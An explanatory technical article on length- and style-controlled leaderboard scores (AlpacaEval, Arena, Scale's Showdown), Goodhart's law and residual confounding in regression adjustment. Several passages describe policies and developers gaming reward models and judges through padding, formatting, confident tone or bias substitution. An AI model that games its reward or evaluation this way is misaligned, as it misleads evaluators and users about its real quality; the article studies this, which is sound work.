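# Goodhart effects when optimizing against style-controlled evaluation metrics

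## What is a style-controlled score, and why does it matter if it becomes a target?

A style-controlled score is a language model's evaluation score, adjusted to estimate what it would be if the compared responses had the same length or formatting. Evaluators publish such scores because people and automated graders tend to favour longer or more neatly formatted answers, even when the content is no better. But developers also choose models by their scores and train models to raise similar scores. An adjustment that works well for existing models may stop working once developers optimize for the score in these ways.

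The best-known style-controlled score comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. In *Does style matter? Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on the site and Anthropic's Claude so low. They imagined one model that is correct but terse and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. To separate style from substance, they counted each response's tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, bold passages and lists, and added the differences between the two responses to the regression that produces the ranking. GPT-4o-mini then fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

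Those four counts are the controlled features. Any other aspect of style that sways voters, such as expressed confidence, is an uncontrolled feature. An uncontrolled feature can later become controlled, as when Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and emotional tone to the regression.

Much now depends on these scores. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Style control has also spread to other rankings, such as the one in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

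### From votes to a score

In a pairwise comparison a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Turning many such verdicts into a ranking takes some care, because a model that met weak opponents will have a flattering win rate. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

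Two models of equal strength are equally likely to win, and a model whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's wins about 73% of the time. Logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and Arena rescales these into its published scores. Style control adds terms to the same regression for stylistic differences between the two responses.

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, the method assumes that the votes are a representative sample, that strength is transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C), and that a chain of matchups connects every model to every other.

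A judge is a language model that compares or grades responses in place of a human rater, which is cheaper but only roughly equivalent. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five judges with human raters and reports Cohen's kappa values between 0.62 and 0.71. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect agreement. The same paper adjusts its judge's verdicts for length, since longer outputs can win without being better. The automated benchmark AlpacaEval popularized this adjustment with its length-controlled (LC) win rate, an estimate of how often a model would beat a baseline if their outputs were equally long.

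Developers train a reward model on preference data, usually with the same Bradley-Terry formula, but they estimate a strength for each response instead of each model. The reward model can then score any new response without further votes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that reducing varied human judgments to one number lets easy cues, such as formatting or an authoritative tone, strongly influence the score. Judges have a similar weakness. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds no correlation between judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

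### Selection and training

A score becomes a target when people use it to select responses or models, or to change how a model writes. Optimization pressure is how strongly either process favours high scores. It acts on a policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

The simplest form of selection is best-of-N, which draws N responses to one prompt and keeps the one that scores highest, without changing the model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the selection pressure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-N it equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$. A thousand draws give about 6 units and sixty thousand only about 10, so even selecting from a very large number of draws stays fairly close to what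 the model would have written without selection.

Developers can do the same with whole models. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Scores are partly luck, so the best of several will on average overstate how good its model is. To show this on the live site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. LMArena disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* notes that the two scores have overlapping confidence intervals and that Singh and colleagues chose the variance in their simulation arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive.

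The operators have the stronger argument about luck. But fresh votes don't correct the score of a variant that won because voters like its manner, since the next few thousand voters will probably like it too. This could plausibly happen. After the Llama 4 release, Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the experimental version on its site was a model customized to optimize for human preference. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, still lets providers test several anonymous variants and see the results privately, and keeps a released model's score preliminary until enough new votes come in.

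The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it positive if testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences. They are right if votes are the goal, but a style-controlled ranking assumes that some of what wins votes is irrelevant to what its readers want to know.

Training changes the policy itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, developers adjust the policy $\pi$ to maximize

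$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's number for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the strengths above) sets the penalty for drifting away from it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, restate the known solution:

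$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one response earns $\beta$ more reward than another, the odds of the policy producing it rather than the other rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. The increase is the same whether the extra reward came from a better argument or an extra heading, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of why a response scored well. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the starting model, true quality was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

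Developers can also train toward a leaderboard less directly. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of Arena-like prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a judge, so the result provides little evidence about human votes. That is a fair defence of the site, but the result still shows that a judge's score can double without a matching gain elsewhere.

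### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, all of which can affect a score for writing.

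Regressional Goodhart is the mildest and cannot be avoided. If the measure is the goal plus noise, choosing a high measure also chooses favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. When goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the expected goal at a measured value $m$ is

$$m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

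If the goal and the measurement error have equal variances, on average half of any lead in the measure comes from error. The rest is real, so raising the measure still advances the goal. The best score among many leaderboard variants is inflated in this way.

Extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, can do actual harm. Gao and colleagues imagine training data in which longer answers are always better. A reward model trained on this data learns that length is good without limit, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, beyond the point where extra length helps. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the statistical version, in which someone fits a simple curve because the higher-order terms are small over the observed range, and selection then moves into the range where they are large. A style control has the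 same weakness because it is also a fitted relationship, and its length coefficient comes from responses of ordinary length.

Causal Goodhart occurs when two things are correlated but increasing one does not increase the other. Gao and colleagues again use length as an example. Including more information tends to make an answer longer, and raters prefer such answers for the information. A reward model trained on those preferences may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Optimizing against it then produces longer answers that may not be more informative.

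Manheim and Garrabrant would reserve the word "causal" for interventions, such as setting the length directly, and this distinction matters when comparing selection with training. In a large collection of answers by many writers, picking the long ones probably does pick informative ones. Among a thousand answers by one model to one prompt, informativeness may vary much less, so that most of the difference in length is padding. A policy in training can also learn to pad. The correlation between length and informativeness in the original data was real in all these cases, but it becomes less useful from one to the next.

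In adversarial Goodhart, another party with different goals influences the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues treat strategic manipulation of judges as an established category of reward hacking. On a leaderboard, the other party can also be the developer, who knows the scoring rule and has commercial reasons to score well, so adversarial Goodhart can occur even if the model does not manipulate the score on purpose.

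Optimizing an imperfect measure sometimes harms the true goal, but not always. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized GPT-3-era policies against the smaller ones. Under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the large model's score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same rise and fall in 19.3% of their experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids with a goal square. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that optimization can also be harmless. When the goal and the measure's error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal keeps improving even though the measure hardly distinguishes among the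 top scorers any longer.

Goodhart's law describes a common danger, and the risk depends largely on how often the measure is badly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when large errors are fairly frequent, even a high correlation between the measure and the goal offers little protection. By their rough rule, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 can safely select the top 14% of candidates, but not a smaller share. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Best-of-N sampling with a thousand draws is even more selective, keeping only the top 0.1%.

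### What a control has to survive

Suppose, to simplify, that a reward model's score is the sum of quality, a bonus for length, a bonus for confident tone, and noise. Before any adjustment, padding is the easiest way to raise the score. If an evaluator estimates the length bonus from a set of responses and subtracts it, padding no longer helps, but a confident tone still does, and most policies can sound confident more easily than they can know more. The adjustment removes one easy way to raise the score but leaves the incentive to find another. Lamparth and colleagues add that spurious features tend to correlate with one another, so a policy that can no longer exploit one will often find a related one to exploit. They call this bias substitution when it happens without any gain in true quality.

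Controlling for length may also fail to stop training from changing it. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a small study, trained a model on the preferences of a judge that favored shorter answers, and the model's responses became drastically shorter. The next attempt used only pairs of responses within 30 characters of each other, to keep the model from learning to be brief. Responses still shrank, to 170 characters, because the judge also favored a colloquial style, which tends to be brief.

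A style control can therefore be good in two ways. It can estimate quality accurately across models that nobody has tuned against it, which is what a reader needs to compare recent releases. An evaluator can check this on audit data, the fixed set of responses used to fit and test the control. The control can also keep estimating quality accurately after someone has selected or trained hard on the adjusted score, which is what a developer needs to use that score as a reward. Audit data alone cannot establish this second property, because the responses needed to test it don't exist until optimization produces them.

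## How is a length- or style-controlled score computed?

For the two best-known style-controlled scores, evaluators fit a regression that predicts each verdict from which models wrote the two responses and how the responses differ in style. They then calculate what the regression would predict if the two styles were the same. AlpacaEval applies this method to a judge's verdicts and adjusts only for length, while Arena applies it to human votes and adjusts for both length and formatting.

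### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval gives every model the same 805 instructions, which resemble what visitors typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to these instructions serve as the baseline. For each instruction, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better than the baseline's. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

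AlpacaEval's designers at first randomized the order of the two answers but did not adjust for length, because human raters in their data also preferred longer answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably would not have worked on people. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced the length-controlled win rate, which treats length as a mediator, a link in the causal chain from the model to the verdict. A model affects the verdict directly through the quality of its answers and indirectly through their length, and the adjustment aims to keep only the direct effect.

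Their regression predicts the chance that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{logistic}(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The first part, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in strength between the two models.

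The second part is the length term. $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much length matters in comparisons between this model and the baseline. The tanh function is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. It equals 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three, so the third standard deviation adds only about 0.03. Dubois and colleagues chose tanh because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns.

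The last part accounts for some instructions suiting the baseline better than others. The baseline might be much stronger at coding than at other tasks, for example. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ values express how strongly each model's results depend on it. Accounting for this variation makes the other estimates more precise, but it does not correct a bias.

To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator leaves out the length term and averages over the instructions:

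$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)\right]$$

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, so the first and last parts are zero, and its length coefficient is 0.8. When its answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. The logistic function turns this into a raw win rate of about 65%. Without the length term, the win rate is 50%.

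Now suppose the model's strength is 0.4 lower than the baseline's. The same extra length still gives it a raw win rate of 55%, but its controlled win rate is 40%. The formula also limits the effect of length. For the equally good model, answers two standard deviations longer raise the raw win rate only from 65% to 68%, and further padding cannot raise it above 69%.

The regression can separate length from quality only because the length difference varies from one instruction to the next. If a model wins mostly where its answers are unusually long, the regression attributes much of its success to length, but if it wins just as often with short answers, the success is attributed to the model itself. If a model's answers were always longer by about the same amount, the regression could hardly separate the two effects.

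The regression estimates three numbers for each model and one for each instruction. With 120 models, there are 1,165 unknowns, and the 96,600 comparisons are plenty to estimate them. Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of the instructions from all models together. They then fix those values and fit each model separately, so that adding a new model leaves the published scores unchanged. They also add a small penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's weakness before attributing them to length. Without this penalty, a developer could truncate the model's bad answers, and the regression would attribute their poor results to their length.

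The adjusted score is still a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 30% into 70%. Both properties hold because the length term is zero when the lengths are equal and changes sign when the models are swapped. Because the formula fits a separate strength for each model, it can also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, even though the judge only compared each of them with the baseline.

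Dubois and colleagues tested two simpler adjustments that others had proposed. A length-balanced win rate averages separately over the instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less, then combines the two averages. It becomes unstable when a model almost always writes more, because the second group is then nearly empty. A length-normalized win rate divides the raw rate by a function of the average length difference. It did surprisingly well, but it no longer behaves like a win rate.

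### Arena's style control

Arena's version has more controlled features but a simpler structure. LMSYS added one term to the Bradley-Terry regression for each of the four controlled features:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

Each $z$ is the difference between the two responses in one feature, and each $\gamma$ is the weight that voters give to that feature. A single fit estimates all the strengths and weights. The style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths, which is equivalent to setting every $z$ to zero.

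The differences are relative. For each feature, LMSYS computes

$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

and then normalizes the result so that the weights are comparable. A response of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 20/1020, or about 0.02. A response of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 20/60, or about 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but it counts roughly 17 times as much in the second, where one response is twice as long as the other.

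AlpacaEval's formula treats equal gaps in length as equal, because it divides them by the same standard deviation. Arena's formula uses a ratio, so 2,000 tokens against 1,000 counts exactly as much as 40 against 20, while AlpacaEval's formula counts the first gap far more. Which formula is better depends on how raters react to length. When one response has no headers, Arena's formula gives the other the maximum value of 1 whether it has one header or twenty.

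AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, while Arena uses one set of weights for all models. On Arena, a model whose extra length is unusually useful therefore gets the same adjustment per unit of length as one that pads its answers. AlpacaEval's coefficients can reflect such differences, but each is estimated from only 805 comparisons.

Length mattered most. With all four features in the regression, its weight was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalizing gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, a response one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the time, while a response with one standard deviation more lists wins about 51%.

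These weights depend on which other features are in the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Responses with many lists tend to be long, so without a length term, the weight for lists includes some of the effect of length. LMArena (2025) re-examined the weights using votes from April to July 2025 and found them fairly stable over time.

### Effects on existing rankings

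On AlpacaEval, the length adjustment mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. Open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback dropped the most in rank. The table shows examples from the March 2024 leaderboard, when the baseline's average length was 2,049.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
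| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Samba-CoE v0.2, best of 16 | 1,578 | 27.0% | 31.5% | none |
| Contextual AI's tuned Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
| Snorkel's tuned Mistral, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

The adjustment moved Snorkel's model from almost 6 percentage points ahead of Claude 3 Opus to more than 10 behind. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias, since their developers may well have been optimizing for AlpacaEval. But the developers may have done so unintentionally, because training on a reward model with a similar length bias would have had the same effect. Best-of-N selection does not always lead to a penalty. The Samba-CoE entry, like Snorkel's, used the best of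 16 draws, but its answers were shorter than the baseline's and its win rate rose after the adjustment.

To check whether the new ranking was better overall, Dubois and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 38 models that appeared on both. They used the Spearman correlation, which considers only the order of the models and equals 1 when two orders are identical. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The length-normalized version reached 0.96 and the length-balanced one 0.95. The improvement from 0.94 to 0.98 has a p-value of 0.07, so it narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

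The higher correlation is evidence that the adjusted judge predicts human votes better, but it doesn't establish that the score measures quality apart from style. Arena did not yet have style control, so its ranking still included the voters' own liking for long answers. The judge probably overvalued length much more than the voters did, so removing its whole length effect brought it closer to them than leaving the effect in place.

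On Arena itself, LMSYS reported how the ranking changed with each group of controls. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

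The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell sharply, which suggests that their style had made up for weaker content. The changes were similar on Arena's harder prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it stayed 6th overall and gained one place on the harder prompts.

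Claude 3 Opus gained far more from the formatting control than from the length control, even though length has by far the largest weight. The change in a model's score depends on both a feature's weight and how much the model's use of that feature differs from its opponents', and Opus probably used much less formatting than they did. It ranked 8th with the formatting control alone and 10th with both. When the regression omits length, the formatting weights absorb part of its effect, so a plainly formatted model scores higher than it should.

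Unlike AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking, Arena's style-controlled ranking had no outside ranking to be compared with. Claude's rise fits many users' impressions, but this is weak evidence that the adjustment is correct, because LMSYS had set out to explain those impressions. LMSYS called its analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

### Where leaderboards use style control now

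Arena introduced style control in August 2024 as an alternative view of the ranking. In May 2025, when the site relaunched as a company, LMArena still described it as just one of the site's features. It later became the default, though the exact date is unclear. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that on August 26, 2025 the operators made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for web-search models, because style had different effects there. This exception implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. Arena says it has logged all changes of method since July 2025, and the log has no entry for the switch to style control, so the switch probably happened before that month.

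Arena's style-controlled text ranking was still the "default view" in October 2026, according to the tracking site LLM Reference. The leaderboard history that Arena released in 2026 includes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and document tasks, but only uncontrolled rankings for the six leaderboards for web development, images and video.

The inputs to style control seem to have stayed much the same. LMArena's July 2025 data release contains 140,000 conversations with votes, along with the token and Markdown counts used for style control (Markdown is the notation behind headers, bold text and lists). It does not mention the emoji and sentiment features that LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* proposed. LMArena has also published the code that computes the rankings, so outsiders can check the method and developers can estimate how it would treat their own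 model's style.

In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to adjust for two biases unrelated to style. It had started turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these comparisons, voters tended to favor the response on the left, and also models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, which now estimates both biases along with the models' strengths.

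Scale AI's Showdown, launched in September 2025, also compares models in the middle of a conversation. Users chat with a model of their choice, and the app occasionally shows a second model's response next to the first. The ranking again comes from a Bradley-Terry regression, with one term for whether a model was already part of the conversation and three style terms for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time.

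Length also had a large effect on Showdown. Responses 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival won only 20% of comparisons, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that a factor not included in the regression could also explain the pattern.

With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. The Gemini models wrote the longest responses and lost the most from the length control. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled only for Markdown.

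Loading time is the hardest of the three to interpret. Controlling for it alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. In Scale AI's data, such reasoning helped on difficult prompts but not on most others. The reasoning that slows a response may also improve it, so the adjustment could remove some real quality along with any effect of the wait.

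Smaller leaderboards have also adopted the approach. DataChef's *How We Rank AI Models in Dutch* describes a ranking for Dutch-language responses that combines Bradley-Terry with a style correction.

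## What does regression adjustment leave uncontrolled?

Residual confounding is the influence of style that remains in a score after adjustment. It occurs when the regression omits a style feature, measures one badly, or models the relationship between a feature and the verdict incorrectly. Adjustment can also remove quality along with style, because longer answers often contain more information, and better measurement of style would not solve this problem.

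### Omitted features

Suppose two models write equally good and equally long answers, but one has a warmer tone, which adds 0.2 to its log-odds of winning. The warmer model then wins $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or about 55%, of comparisons. Leaderboards usually convert log-odds to points by multiplying them by $400/\ln 10$, about 174, which gives the warmer model a lead of about 35 points. Controlling for length removes none of this lead, because the two models' answers are equally long.

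That lead is about twice the gap between the two identical models that Singh and colleagues submitted to Arena, and more votes would not shrink the lead. After 10,000 votes between the warmer model and the other one, the standard error of the win rate would be half a percentage point, so the warmer model would appear clearly stronger on the leaderboard.

The same thing happens in a full regression. Let $q$ be a model's quality, $z$ the difference in length between two answers and $w$ the difference in warmth, and suppose voters respond to all three:

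$$\text{log-odds that } A \text{ beats } B = q_A - q_B + \gamma z + \delta w$$

The difference in warmth partly reflects the models' average warmth, $t_A$ and $t_B$, and may partly rise with length:

$$w = t_A - t_B + \kappa z + \text{noise}$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$(q_A + \delta t_A) - (q_B + \delta t_B) + (\gamma + \delta\kappa)\,z + \text{noise}$$

A regression that omits warmth therefore estimates each model's strength as $q + \delta t$ instead of $q$, an error called omitted-variable bias. The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression.

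The length weight is also wrong. It becomes $\gamma + \delta\kappa$, so if warmer answers tend to be longer, the regression attributes some of the effect of warmth to length. A model that writes long but neutral answers then loses points for warmth its answers don't have.

Vocabulary is one example of an uncontrolled feature. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. They measured vocabulary variety as the share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 tokens. After they accounted for length, formatting, sentence structure and the models' identities, an answer one standard deviation more varied than its rival had 16.8% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 27 Elo points.

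Vocabulary variety had almost no correlation with length (0.05), so controlling for length would leave nearly all of variety's effect in the score. That effect may not be a bias, since precise technical terms also make vocabulary more varied. But the choice of controls affects the rankings. GPT-5.3 rose 18 places when Zilinskas and colleagues controlled only for formatting, and 43 places when they also controlled for length and language, using slightly fewer votes. With all the controls, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places from their uncontrolled rank.

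A leaderboard that copies another's list of style features also fails to control for whatever that list omits. *RSI Arena* (2026) uses the same four features as Arena. It says Arena's style-controlled ranking has been the default view since May 2025.

An evaluator can add more features, but no list describes a text completely. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, study how one attribute of a text, such as humor, affects readers when the rest of the text stays the same. Since the analyst can only summarize the rest with a limited set of measurements, the estimate has an error, for which they derive a limit:

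$$|\text{error}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Here $\sigma$ is large when the measurements predict readers' reactions poorly, and $\nu$ is large when the attribute rarely varies independently of the measurements. $C_Y$ and $C_D$ express how much the omitted features would add to the analysis. The analyst has to assume values for both because nobody measured those features.

Adding measurements lowers $\sigma$ but tends to raise $\nu$. When the measurements are detailed enough, texts that have the attribute rarely resemble texts that lack it, so few comparable texts remain. The same problem arises on a leaderboard, even one that measures warmth perfectly, if some models are almost always warm and the others almost never are.

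### Badly measured features

Evaluators mostly want to remove the reward for padding, which is text that makes an answer longer without adding anything. They use token counts because tokens are easy to count, but the count also includes useful text, so it measures padding badly.

Let $p$ be the difference in padding between two answers and $e$ the difference in useful text, so that the measured difference in length is $z = p + e$. Suppose for now that padding adds $\delta p$ to the log-odds and that useful text has no effect beyond what the models' strengths already include. If $p$ and $e$ vary independently, the regression gives length a weight of $\lambda\delta$, where

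$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

Statisticians call $\lambda$ the reliability of the measurement. It is 1 if all variation in length comes from padding, and 0 if none of it does.

If padding gains a model 0.5 in log-odds, or 87 points, the adjustment removes only the fraction $\lambda$ of this gain. With a reliability of 0.8, 17 points remain, and with 0.4, 52 remain. At a reliability of 0.4, the same length weight also wrongly subtracts 35 points from a model that didn't pad but whose answers are longer by the same amount because of useful text.

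Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream. On hot days, people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. In 120 simulated days, the correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, only reduced it to 0.33. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times, and in 92% of runs the spurious relationship was still statistically significant after controlling for the ratings.

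Collecting more data makes such false findings more likely. With 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 25% of the time. At a reliability of 0.4, the rate is 76%. The error stays about the same size as the sample grows, but the estimate looks more certain. Leaderboards with hundreds of thousands of votes are exposed to this problem, and their narrow confidence intervals account only for sampling error.

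Westfall and Yarkoni also found that a moderately reliable control could produce more false positives than a very unreliable one, which would make a rough measure of padding seem worse than none. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, trace this result to the assumption that the control and the variable of interest are equally unreliable. When only the control has measurement error, a more reliable control always removes more of the false relationship. A leaderboard is closer to this case, because its operator knows exactly which model wrote each answer. A better measure of padding should therefore help, as long as padding is what the evaluator needs to remove.

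In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. When they lengthened steps by repeating text or rewriting it wordily, without changing the reasoning, the rewards went up. They thought a token count missed redundant phrasing and wordy transitions, so they trained a second model to estimate how much of the reward comes from verbosity.

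They then had Llama 3 70B write 16 solutions to each of 500 problems and kept the one with the highest reward. A simple length penalty shortened the chosen solutions from 556 to 495 tokens but left their accuracy at 44.8%. The learned estimate shortened them to 313 tokens and raised accuracy to 49.2%. With two other models, the gains in accuracy on these problems were 1 percentage point or less. Mathematics problems also have correct answers to train and test against, which leaderboards for open-ended conversation mostly lack.

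Even the token count can be wrong. In 11% of the French conversations, users kept chatting after they voted, so a count for the whole conversation would have included text the voter had not yet seen. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore reconstructed what was on the screen at the time of each vote.

### The wrong curve and one weight for every prompt

A regression also has to assume how a feature's effect changes as the feature increases. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly.

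Suppose raters add 0.01 to an answer's log-odds of winning for each token up to 100 and nothing after that. If answers are spread evenly between 0 and 400 tokens, a linear adjustment fits a line that rises by about 0.0016 per token. An answer that grows from 20 to 100 tokens gains 0.8, but the adjustment removes only 0.125 of that. The adjustment also subtracts 0.47, or about 81 Elo points, when an answer grows from 100 to 400 tokens, even though raters give no credit for the extra length. A model could therefore do well on the adjusted score by writing answers of about 100 tokens, whether or not its users needed more.

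Zhao and colleagues compared a linear length penalty with their own curved correction on pairs of answers with known human preferences. An ordinary reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B picked the preferred answer 81% of the time when it was the longer one and 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. The linear penalty changed these figures only to 80% and 59%, while the curved correction changed them to 74% and 66% and kept overall accuracy at about 70%. Some of the preference for length that the curved correction removed may not have been bias, but the linear penalty left most of it in place.

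AlpacaEval and Arena both use curves that flatten, which avoids the worst of this problem. But the effect of a given length gap can also depend on how long the answers are, which AlpacaEval's formula ignores. In the French data, one standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, 6% among longer ones, and 8% overall. If a standard deviation means the same in both groups, an adjustment based on the overall figure removes only about a fifth of the advantage that extra length gives among shorter answers. Arena's relative measure of length should handle this difference better.

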